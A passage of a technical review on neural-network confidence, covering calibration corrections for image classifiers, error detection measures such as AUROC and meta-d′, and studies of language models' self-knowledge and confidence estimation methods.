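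This single number reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Guo and colleagues tried it on 19 pairs of network and dataset, four of which involved text, and it helped in 18. The exception was a set of news articles on which ECE was already below 1%. More flexible corrections often did worse. One that learned a separate weight for every pair of labels raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%, because it had to fit more than 10,000 numbers on too few images. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training.

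With only two labels, temperature scaling also preserves the order of confidence between images, so it can't affect AUROC. With more labels, the order can change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives the formula. If rⱼ is the original probability of rival label j divided by that of the chosen label, the confidence at temperature T is

1 / (1 + Σ rⱼ^(1/T)).

Changing T can reverse which of two photographs has the higher confidence. Suppose one photograph has a single rival label, a quarter as probable as the chosen one, so its confidence is 1/1.25 = 0.80. Another has 20 rivals, each a hundredth as probable as the chosen label, so its confidence is 1/1.2 = 0.83. At T = 2, the formula replaces each ratio with its square root. The quarter becomes a half, and the first photograph's confidence falls to 0.67. Each hundredth becomes a tenth, so the 20 ratios add up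 to 2 and the second photograph's confidence falls to 0.33.

### Mixup, label smoothing and focal loss

Guo and colleagues judged their corrections mainly by calibration error. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023, first presented at a conference in 2022), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues asked whether calibrated confidence is also better at picking out wrong answers. They trained four types of network on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and on CIFAR-100. Within each type, the networks had the same architecture, data and training schedule, and differed only in a method meant to improve calibration. They repeated each experiment three times and averaged the results.

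The experiments covered five such methods. *Mixup* trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. *Label smoothing* lowers the target probability for the right label from 1 to a value such as 0.9 and shares the remainder among the other labels. *Focal loss* gives less weight to images that the network already labels correctly with high confidence. Of the other two methods, one penalises large logits and the other penalises differences between the predictions for images in the same category.

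The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results for two of the networks. The last two rows are for methods designed to improve error detection. CRL, an earlier method, trains the network to rank images by how often it has labelled them correctly during training. Zhu and colleagues developed the other method, FMFP.

| Training method | ResNet110: ECE | ResNet110: AUROC | DenseNet: ECE | DenseNet: AUROC |
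|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.14% | 0.908 | 2.96% | 0.929 |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 0.869 | 1.39% | 0.912 |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 0.907 | 1.36% | 0.923 |
| CRL | 1.65% | 0.929 | 0.95% | 0.936 |
| FMFP | 0.50% | 0.938 | 0.52% | 0.949 |

Mixup and focal loss both improved calibration, but neither improved error detection. The size of the calibration gain was also a poor predictor of how much error detection worsened. On ResNet110, focal loss reduced ECE by more than half and left AUROC practically unchanged, while mixup reduced ECE by much less and lowered AUROC by 0.038.

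On CIFAR-10, AUROC was below the standard network's for all five methods on all four networks, although a few of the 20 differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Label smoothing did the most harm. It lowered ResNet110's AUROC from 0.908 to 0.819 and more than doubled its AURC, from 0.0099 to 0.0245. The effects on CIFAR-100 were smaller, and label smoothing lowered the AUROC of three of the networks by 0.010 to 0.022. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

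The case against mixup is weaker than it looks from these AUROC figures. A threshold that flags 5% of right answers catches 55% of the standard ResNet110's errors on CIFAR-10 and 59% of the mixup version's. Mixup did better by this measure on all four networks, though some of the gaps were well within the variation between runs. Its AUROC is lower because the errors left unflagged are harder to distinguish from right answers. Someone who can review only a few answers might still prefer mixup.

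Mixup also made some networks more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the wide ResNet, another of the four networks, had a slightly better AURC with mixup than with standard training (0.0505 compared with 0.0520), despite a slightly lower AUROC. Zhu and colleagues also report AURC minus the best value possible at each network's accuracy. Mixup was worse on that measure (0.0320 compared with 0.0302), so its better AURC came from fewer mistakes rather than better detection of them.

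### Why right and wrong answers overlap more

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to the way the training penalties lower confidence on every image, including those the network labels correctly. This also brings average confidence closer to accuracy. In their plots, label smoothing makes the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap much more than standard training does.

The penalties change the order of the confidences because they affect some images more than others. Lowering all the confidences in proportion would leave their order unchanged, so lower confidence on right answers can't be the whole explanation. Under standard training, the loss keeps falling as confidence in the right label approaches 1, so the easiest images tend to end up with the highest confidence. With a smoothed target of 0.9, the loss rises when confidence goes above 0.9. An unmistakable photograph of a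 horse and a slightly blurred one may both end up near 0.9, along with some deer that the network has mistaken for horses. The training has removed information about which images were easy, and a later correction to the confidence values can't restore it.

The researchers also found that mixup and label smoothing increased ECE calculated on right answers alone. This is weaker evidence, because accuracy in that group is 100% by definition. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would look underconfident on its right answers unless it was 100% confident in all of them.

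### A training method that improved both

Zhu and colleagues' own method improved both calibration and error detection, so the two need not conflict. It looks for *flat minima*, which are settings of the network's weights where small changes barely increase the loss. They reason that a right answer with a wide margin over the other classes should stay the same under such changes, while a wrong answer is more likely to have a narrow margin and low confidence.

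FMFP combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimization trains the weights so that the loss stays low even after the most damaging small change to them. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from many points during training. FMFP had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than standard training in all eight pairings of network and dataset. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, ECE fell from 15.7% to 3.4% and AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.872.

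Flat minima may help partly by preventing AUROC from falling late in training. When Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC declined in the final phase even as test accuracy continued to rise. Stopping early would have preserved the higher AUROC but given lower accuracy. With flat minima, AUROC kept improving until the end of training.

Weight averaging alone, one of the component techniques, improved error detection but slightly worsened calibration. For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 0.878 to 0.892 and ECE from 7.2% to 7.6%. Together with the mixup and focal loss results, this is good evidence that a training method can change either property without improving the other. The comparison is well controlled because the networks differ only in their training.

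A new training method also changes which images the network gets wrong, so it is harder to tell how much of an AUROC difference comes from the confidence itself. FMFP, for instance, made the networks more accurate. The results also may not carry over to other kinds of system. In these classifiers, the answer and the confidence come from the same logits, so any penalty on the logits affects both. A language model that states its confidence in words, or an agent with a separate confidence module like Xie's, could respond differently.

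### The case for class-by-class scaling

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, replied that suitable calibration can help error detection in some tasks. They argued that most methods treat overconfidence as the only problem and make underconfident predictions worse. By their summary measure, nine of 13 networks already trained on ImageNet leaned toward underconfidence. These included six of the seven vision transformers, a type of network introduced after Guo and colleagues published their results in 2017.

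A single temperature can't correct overconfidence in one category and underconfidence in another. When Ao and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the original vision transformer, the share of categories with underconfident predictions rose from 48% to 61%, even though overall ECE fell from 2.2% to 0.9%. Overall ECE can fall in this way because opposite errors in different subgroups cancel.

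Their method gives each category its own temperature. It calculates average confidence minus accuracy for each category, rescales the results so that the largest is 1, and sets

Tₖ = T × (1 + γ × scoreₖ).

A tuned number γ controls how far the temperatures can differ. When γ is positive, overconfident categories get higher temperatures and underconfident ones get lower temperatures. For ConvMixer on ImageNet, ECE was 17.4% without correction, 8.9% with one temperature and 0.8% with a temperature for each category. For EfficientNet, the figures were 14.5%, 14.4% and 1.4%. EfficientNet was underconfident overall, and a T below 1 raises every confidence, so a single temperature helped surprisingly little. The comparison may therefore overstate the advantage of the new method. For an older 34-layer ResNet, the two methods did equally well.

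To test error detection, Ao and colleagues removed the most uncertain answers, as if sending them to an expert, and measured accuracy on the rest. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, only temperature scaling and its class-by-class version beat the uncorrected 50-layer network. The class-by-class version outperformed ordinary temperature scaling mainly when experts received between 15% and 40% of the images. The paper presents these results as curves, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

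The same experiment supports Zhu and colleagues' finding that training penalties such as label smoothing and focal loss tend to hurt error detection. The network trained with label smoothing was the most accurate on the full set of images, but it fell behind once just 5% of them were removed. A variant of focal loss and another form of label smoothing also failed to beat the uncorrected network. The two groups disagree about corrections made after training, as Zhu and colleagues found no benefit from temperature scaling and Ao and colleagues found some.

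This difference may come from how the two groups ranked the answers. Zhu and colleagues used the probability of the chosen label, while Ao and colleagues used entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread over all the labels and responds differently to a change in temperature. The two groups also used different networks and images.

### Large comparisons and later results

Temperature scaling seems to have only a small effect on error detection, and the direction varies. Zhu and colleagues found that detection got slightly worse when they chose T on held-out images, as is usual, and improved by a negligible amount when they chose the best possible T using the test images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites 2023 work by Galil and colleagues that found small improvements in practice. In its own experiments, which trained three sizes of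 network on CIFAR-100 with five runs each, temperature scaling consistently reduced ECE but left the gap between the accuracy–coverage curve and that of a perfect ranking almost unchanged.

Some more complicated corrections are riskier. The same paper reports a 2024 finding by Le-Coz and colleagues that replacing confidences with the success rates of their bins consistently lowers AUROC, and so does adjusting the logits separately for each category. Binning creates ties, as rounding does. The result for category-by-category adjustment is a reason for caution about class-by-class scaling, although the methods aren't identical.

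In the 2025 experiments, *deep ensembles*, which average the predictions of five networks trained from different random starting points, improved error detection the most. Networks that agree on an easy image may disagree on a difficult one, so the average contains information that a single network's confidence lacks. However, deep ensembles require training and running five networks instead of one. Self-adaptive training, which revises the labels of uncertain images during training, slightly improved both calibration and detection.

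Despite these gains from more elaborate monitors, the large comparison by Jaeger and colleagues discussed earlier found that the plain probability of the chosen label was often hard to beat. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, extended their earlier study to methods designed to detect images from categories absent from training. Many of these methods made ordinary mistakes harder to find, because they lowered confidence on familiar images that the network had labelled correctly. A system that monitors for unfamiliar inputs may therefore need a separate test of how well it detects mistakes on familiar ones.

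Changes in the images can worsen error detection by more than a better training method improves it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images corrupted in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The average AUROC of the standard ResNet110 fell from 0.908 to 0.795. FMFP remained better, but its AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.847, lower than the standard network's on clean images. The 2025 paper found that error detection also moved further from the ideal when a cancer classifier received images from a different hospital system.

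The same paper describes a way to check whether a classifier's confidence could be improved, which is to train a second predictor to estimate, from the image or the network's internal features, whether each answer will be wrong. If this predictor outperforms the network's own confidence, the image or features contained evidence of mistakes that the confidence did not reflect. The paper draws on a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links this test to *multicalibration*, which requires confidence to match accuracy within many subgroups as well as overall. Some errors would remain undetectable even if a classifier passed the test. On CIFAR-10 photographs that human labellers disagreed about, accuracy at a given level of coverage fell as disagreement increased, and adjusting the confidence cannot settle what an ambiguous photograph shows.

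## Experiments that separate self-knowledge from task ability

Differences in accuracy complicate comparisons of self-knowledge between any systems, as they did for the image classifiers. A system that does its first-order task better will usually have a higher AUROC even if it is no better at judging its own answers, because the evidence that produces an answer also indicates how far to trust it. For example, someone with sharp eyesight reads most road signs correctly and can easily tell which ones were too far away, while someone with poor eyesight sees nearly every sign as a blur, so their right and wrong guesses feel much alike.

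### Signal detection theory

*Signal detection theory* makes this precise for tasks with two possible answers. Suppose a system must classify sentences as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces internal evidence, x, and that its average is higher for positive sentences. It also assumes that x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of sentence. The distance between the two averages, *d′* ("d-prime"), measures ability on the first-order task. The system answers "positive" when x exceeds a cutoff, the *decision criterion* c, which is measured from the midpoint between the averages.

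Let H be the share of positive sentences that the system calls positive, and F the share of negative sentences that it wrongly calls positive. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If H is 0.9 and F is 0.3, d′ is 1.81 and c is −0.38, which means that the system leans toward "positive". Another system with an H of 0.7 and an F of 0.1 has the same d′, but its c is +0.38, so it leans equally far toward "negative".

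An ideal observer bases its confidence on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. With c at zero and both kinds of sentence equally common, the theory gives the best AUROC that anyone could achieve from this evidence:

| d′ | Share of answers right | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All three observers use their evidence perfectly. Their AUROCs differ only because some have better evidence than others.

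### What a ratio of 0.7 means

In 2012 the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction called *meta-d′*, which is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a person or system actually gave. The calculation starts with the ordinary d′ and the criterion, c. If ratings run from 1 to 5, it adds four cutoffs on each side of the criterion to divide the evidence into five levels of confidence. It then finds the d′ and cutoffs that make the observed ratings most likely, while keeping the criterion in the same relative position. Because the cutoffs can move, a person who gives high ratings to everything should in theory get the same meta-d′ as a more cautious person with the same information.

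Dividing meta-d′ by d′, which has the same units, gives a measure of *metacognitive efficiency*, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to what first-order performance allows. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. A ratio of 0.7 means that they separate right from wrong only as well as the ratings of an ideal observer whose d′ is 30% lower than the system's, not that the system detects 70% of its errors.

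Suppose one system has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′/d′ ratio of 0.7. Its meta-d′ is 1.4, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72, compared with 0.80 if its ratio were 1. A second system has a d′ of 1 and a ratio of 1, so its AUROC is 0.66. The first system has the higher AUROC even though it makes poorer use of its evidence.

The ratio can also exceed 1. *Metacognitive insight into cognitive performance in Huntington's disease gene carriers* explains that someone may have information beyond the perceptual evidence. For example, a person might realise just after pressing a button that it was the wrong one. The clinical study used the ratio so that differences in perception would not distort its comparison of patients and healthy people.

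### Doubts from human experiments

Psychologists can also reduce differences in ability by changing the task. *Intention offloading*, a study of when people set themselves reminders, adjusted the difficulty of perceptual tasks to keep each person's accuracy near 70%. Even so, it used the ratio in place of an earlier experiment's AUROC.

The ratio also has problems. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six sets of human data from two-choice tasks. To check that each measure responded to self-knowledge, Rahnev altered some of the ratings, lowering confidence by one point on right answers and raising it by one point on wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, altering 6% of the trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.72. The measures depended only weakly on people's preference for one answer or for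 high ratings, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task.

Studies disagree about how much the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ depends on task performance. In earlier work, Rahnev and Shekhar found that AUROC and meta-d′ depended strongly on performance but the ratio did not. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, found that the ratio did depend on performance, though weakly enough to be tolerable. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing worked much worse, because the difference fell sharply as performance rose. The ratio also had poor test–retest reliability with the usual numbers of trials, so a person's score in one session is a weak guide to their score in the next.

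*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that the ratio also changed when experimenters told people to favour speed or accuracy. Its simulations showed the same effect, which suggests a fault in the measure rather than a real change in self-knowledge.

AUROC depends more on task ability than the ratio does, so it is not a better measure of self-knowledge. Rahnev still considers the ratio a good default. But if two systems have very different values of d′, a small difference in their ratios is weak evidence that one has better self-knowledge.

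### Three language models and three two-choice tasks

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied the method to three language models released in 2025. The models did three tasks, deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences on the sentiment task and 10,000 on each of the other two, with a new conversation for every sentence.

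| Task | Model | d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
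| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

Every ratio was clearly below 1, so all the models lost some of the information that their answers contained. DeepSeek's results show most clearly why the correction matters. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 on sentiment to 0.565 on the missing word, while its ratio stayed between 0.65 and 0.71, with no significant difference between tasks. The AUROC fell mainly because DeepSeek was worse at the missing-word task, not because its self-knowledge collapsed. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9.

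AUROC and the ratio can even rank two models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task, 0.805 to 0.668, but a lower ratio, 0.69 to 0.77. Few people would need to compare different models on different tasks, and Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the problem. When they compared models on the same task, the two measures mostly led to the same conclusions. AUROC is therefore a reasonable way to choose between models of similar ability on one task, but a poor way to compare one model's self-knowledge across subjects.

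A good ratio also doesn't guarantee useful ratings. Mistral used essentially two of the five confidence levels on some tasks. On the missing-word task, its meta-d′ of 0.86 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.64 with finely graded ratings, but its actual AUROC was 0.546. Meta-d′ takes poor use of the scale into account, but a person deciding which answers to check sees only the ratings.

On the sentiment task, Mistral and DeepSeek were right less than half the time when they gave the lowest rating. The task had only two possible answers, so switching to the other answer in these cases would have improved their accuracy. These cases made up under 2% of the answers.

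An earlier study, *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reported more stable results with a closely related ratio. It tested older models by turning multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.55, GPT-3.5 0.48 and LLaMA2 0.32. When GPT-3.5 simply stated its confidence, its ratios on eight datasets all fell between 0.319 and 0.328, which the researchers took as evidence that they had removed the effect of task difficulty. Such close agreement is surprising, because Servajean and Servajean's 95% intervals were more than 0.1 wide even with 10,000 sentences per estimate.

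### Changing the criterion when an answer is risky

Self-knowledge should also affect what a system does. If wrongly calling a sentence positive would be harmful, the system should move its criterion so that it gives that answer only when the evidence is strong. Servajean and Servajean repeated their three tasks without asking for confidence. In some prompts they said that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and in others they did not mention risk.

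GPT-5 moved its criterion in the appropriate direction every time. In the speech-or-writing task, c was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about the first answer and +1.00 with a warning about the second. If a system with a d′ of 2.3 moved c from −0.13 to −1.21, it would correctly label 48% of first-category sentences instead of 85%, and 99% of second-category sentences instead of 90%. The other models usually made smaller changes. The shift was significant and in the right direction in 25 of 27 comparisons between prompts, although three of those 25 shifts were too small to be clearly important.

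A shift in c alone does not show that a model is using its uncertainty, because the model could be switching some of its risky answers at random. But random switching lowers d′, because it changes strongly supported answers as often as doubtful ones. In the example, switching half of the risky answers at random would produce the same kind of bias but reduce d′ from 2.3 to about 1.45. Most of the observed values of d′ did not clearly change, which suggests that the models mainly changed weakly supported answers. The evidence is less clear for GPT-5, which accounted for three of the four significant differences in d′, including one of 41%.

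### Open questions need another measure

Most questions that people ask a language model, such as who wrote a novel, don't have two fixed answers that can serve as the categories for calculating d′. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that if researchers use "right" and "wrong" as the categories instead, they have to calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ then comes out near 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge, and the remaining differences mostly reflect whether confidence varies more on right answers or on wrong ones.

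Cacioli had used the ratio this way himself in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026). He gave one small model the same 3,000 open questions twice, changing only the precision of its stored weights. The ratio for arts and literature rose from 0.61, the lowest of four subjects, to 1.54, the highest, but the subjects' ranking by AUROC did not change. Besides the problem with open questions, every d′ was below 1, and dividing meta-d′ by a small number magnifies any error in it. An error of 0.2 in meta-d′ changes the ratio by 0.1 if d′ is 2, but by 0.5 if d′ is 0.4.

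The replacement measure comes from information theory and builds on work that Peter Dayan published in 2023. It is

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H(correct) is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how uncertain one is about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence. I(correct; confidence) is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing it. For a system that gets 90% of its answers right, the entropy is 0.469 bits. Monitor C's confidence reduces it by 30%, to 0.329 bits, so C scores 0.30. Monitor A scores 0 and monitor B scores 1. Like resolution, the measure uses only the success rate at each level of confidence, not the confidence numbers themselves.

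Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question at seven settings of *temperature*, which here controls how random its choice of words is, for a total of 224,000 answers. The confidence was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its answer. Because chance makes the information look larger than it is, he estimated this bias by shuffling the confidences among the answers and then subtracted it. These are the results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

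| Model | Accuracy | Normalised information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 |

The least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model had the least, but these results do not support a general rule. Earlier versions of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and information, but the automatic grader had been rejecting right answers that came inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and lowered its information score from 0.328 to 0.206. Across only four models, the rank correlation between accuracy and information is now −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on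 Natural Questions. Human checkers found that about 18% of the answers the corrected grader rejects are right.

Other findings held after the correction. Confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models. Raising the temperature reduced accuracy, but for three models it hardly changed how informative their confidence was. The measure also predicted which models would benefit most from selective prediction. If each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy would rise by 26 points for Llama-3-8B-Base but by only 17 for Gemma.

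However, AUROC ranks the four models in the same order, so the new measure did not change the conclusion here. It also does not do the same job as meta-d′, because dividing by the entropy adjusts for how often answers are right but not for how much evidence the system had. On a two-choice task, an ideal observer would score about 0.06 with a d′ of 1 and 0.19 with a d′ of 2, even though it uses all its evidence in both cases. The measure is a sound way to describe how much can be learned from confidence about open answers, but the problem of separating self-knowledge from ability on such questions remains unsolved.

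### The confidence scale

A model can appear to have more or less self-knowledge depending on the scale it uses to report confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for confidence on the usual 0–100 scale and found that three numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

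They then varied the scale. A range of 0 to 20 gave the highest average ratio, and every model did better on it than on 0 to 100. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 did worst. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models still chose numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell to 0.69. The models also still preferred round numbers on unusual scales. With a range of 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of ratings were multiples of five. With a range of 3 to 38, one model gave ratings well outside the permitted range 21% of the time.

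These results firmly establish the habit of choosing round numbers, but the ratios are harder to trust. Dai and Wang used arithmetic problems and multiple-choice questions, and they calculated d′ from the confidence ratings instead of two-choice answers, so Cacioli's objection applies. They also counted confidence as high only above 90% or 95% of the scale's range. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a rating of 5 qualifies, so the poor result for that scale may partly reflect the threshold. Researchers who compare two models should at least give both the same scale.

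### Tests that don't ask for a confidence rating

A model can avoid numerical scales by answering yes or no. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's replies matched its performance 90.7% of the time, but always saying yes would have matched 92.7% of the time, because the model answered that share of the questions correctly. The researchers therefore applied the d′ formula to the replies, with H as the share of "yes" on questions the model got right and F as the share on those it got wrong. Gemini scored 0.68, below GPT 5.2 at 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.95. The formula removes the effect of a tendency to say yes but, unlike the ratio, doesn't adjust for ability.

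Park and colleagues also showed that training can improve self-knowledge without improving task accuracy. They made many slightly altered copies of a model, scored each copy on its answers and its claims to know them, and moved the model's weights toward those of the highest-scoring copies. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%. The larger models in the study also became more accurate, so their results separate the two abilities less clearly.

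Other experiments infer confidence from choices. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* compared people's bets on their own memory with their direct statements about it, and found higher metacognitive efficiency in the bets. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, devised a similar test for language models, the Delegate Game. The model receives 50 practice questions, with feedback on whether a fictional teammate got each one right. It then chooses whether to answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's right answers. A model that can identify the questions it is likely to get wrong should delegate them.

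A model might delegate hard questions because it recognises that almost anyone would find them hard, which doesn't require self-knowledge. Ackerman therefore controlled for features such as topic, question length and, for some question sets, human ratings of difficulty. When a model's word probabilities were available, he also controlled for its estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured the remaining correlation between the decision to delegate and whether the model had answered the same question correctly in an earlier test.

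This correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 and four sets of science and factual questions. Many models showed a statistically significant effect, but few on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. The correlations were low partly because of poor internal signals, since a model can't delegate well if its uncertainty barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. When Ackerman compared delegation with how widely the model had spread its probabilities over the possible answers, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models therefore acted on their uncertainty more consistently than the correlation with correctness suggests.

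Models often relied on misleading cues as well. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. OpenAI's models usually delegated too little, sometimes even when the teammate had a perfect record. A model with good self-knowledge should be able to make the team more accurate than either member alone, but only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

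Ackerman's second test measures whether a model can predict what it would say. The model is given a question from the earlier test and told that its previous answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. If it can work out its earlier answer, it should choose a different one. Many models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that their previous response had been lost. The best model achieved about half of the possible increase. Only three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini) had results on both multiple-choice sets that Ackerman could not explain by a simpler strategy, such as guessing at random or picking an implausible option. These were not the models that did best at delegating, so estimating how likely an answer is to be right may be a different skill from predicting what that answer would be.

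## Comparisons of confidence methods in language models

How well a language model appears to judge its own answers depends partly on how researchers obtain its confidence. They commonly use four methods, and the same model can be well calibrated under one and badly calibrated under another.

### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers get lower products because they contain more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. This confidence measure takes almost no extra computation, but it measures how likely the model was to write those particular words, so a correct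 answer with many possible phrasings may get a low value.

The model can also state its confidence as a number, as in the conjecture study. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users and other programs usually see only the model's text, so they rely on this stated confidence. But the number varies with the wording of the prompt, and chat models are more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user. In a related method, researchers ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

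Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Yona and colleagues define this confidence as one minus the share of repeated answers that contradict the original, so if two out of ten contradict it, the confidence is 0.8. This multiplies the computation needed for each question, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

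A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text, to estimate the chance that its answer is right. The simplest probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a probability. Researchers fit the weights on answers marked right or wrong and leave the language model unchanged. Building a probe requires access to the model's activations.

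Probes can pick up information that a model's text leaves out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model that forecasts world events and on two general models. In all three, the probes had a lower ECE than the stated confidence. They also removed influential news articles from the forecasting model's prompts. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. The probes predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

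### Ten methods on six reasoning models

The broadest comparison is *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 347,496 answers from six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters that all write out their reasoning before they answer. The questions covered mathematics, medicine, law, finance and general reasoning. Most of the methods needed training, and the researchers trained them on 10,000 questions from datasets not used for testing. Several methods first divide the reasoning into stretches, each containing one line of thought.

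| Method | What it uses | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YVCE | Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.603 |
| PHSV | A probe on each stretch | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.598 |
| TLCC-Conv | Token probabilities in each stretch | 0.178 | 0.222 | 0.639 |
| SFHS-Conv | Activations from all stretches in order | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0.653 |
| GNN-CD | Changes in a probe's output between stretches | 0.174 | 0.223 | 0.651 |
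| GNN-SR-Transformer | Activations, with links between related stretches | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.656 |
| GNN-SB-GCN | Activations, with links between successive stretches | 0.150 | 0.216 | 0.653 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | The same, with a different network | 0.154 | 0.217 | 0.659 |
| ETTIN | The text of the reasoning | 0.160 | 0.217 | 0.672 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The text and its division into stretches | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.670 |

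Khanmohammadi and colleagues' results give little support to the persistent trade-off they describe between calibration and discrimination. They base the claim on the fact that no method has both the best ECE and the best AUROC. However, ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE, and its AUROC is only 0.002 below the best, a small gap given that each method's AUROC typically varied by 0.02 to 0.04 from one language model to another. Across all ten methods, the better-calibrated ones mostly had higher AUROCs too, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, whereas a trade-off would produce a negative correlation.

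Optimizing only one property can still harm the other. In preliminary runs, choosing settings for AUROC alone often led to very poor calibration. For the main results, the researchers therefore chose each method's settings using a weighted average of AUROC (60%) and calibration (40%).

Stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.307, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 0.5 would get. Recalibration could correct the stated values, but if it kept their order, the AUROC would remain at 0.603. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the trained methods had learned from thousands of marked answers, while the language models had not been trained in this way to state their confidence.

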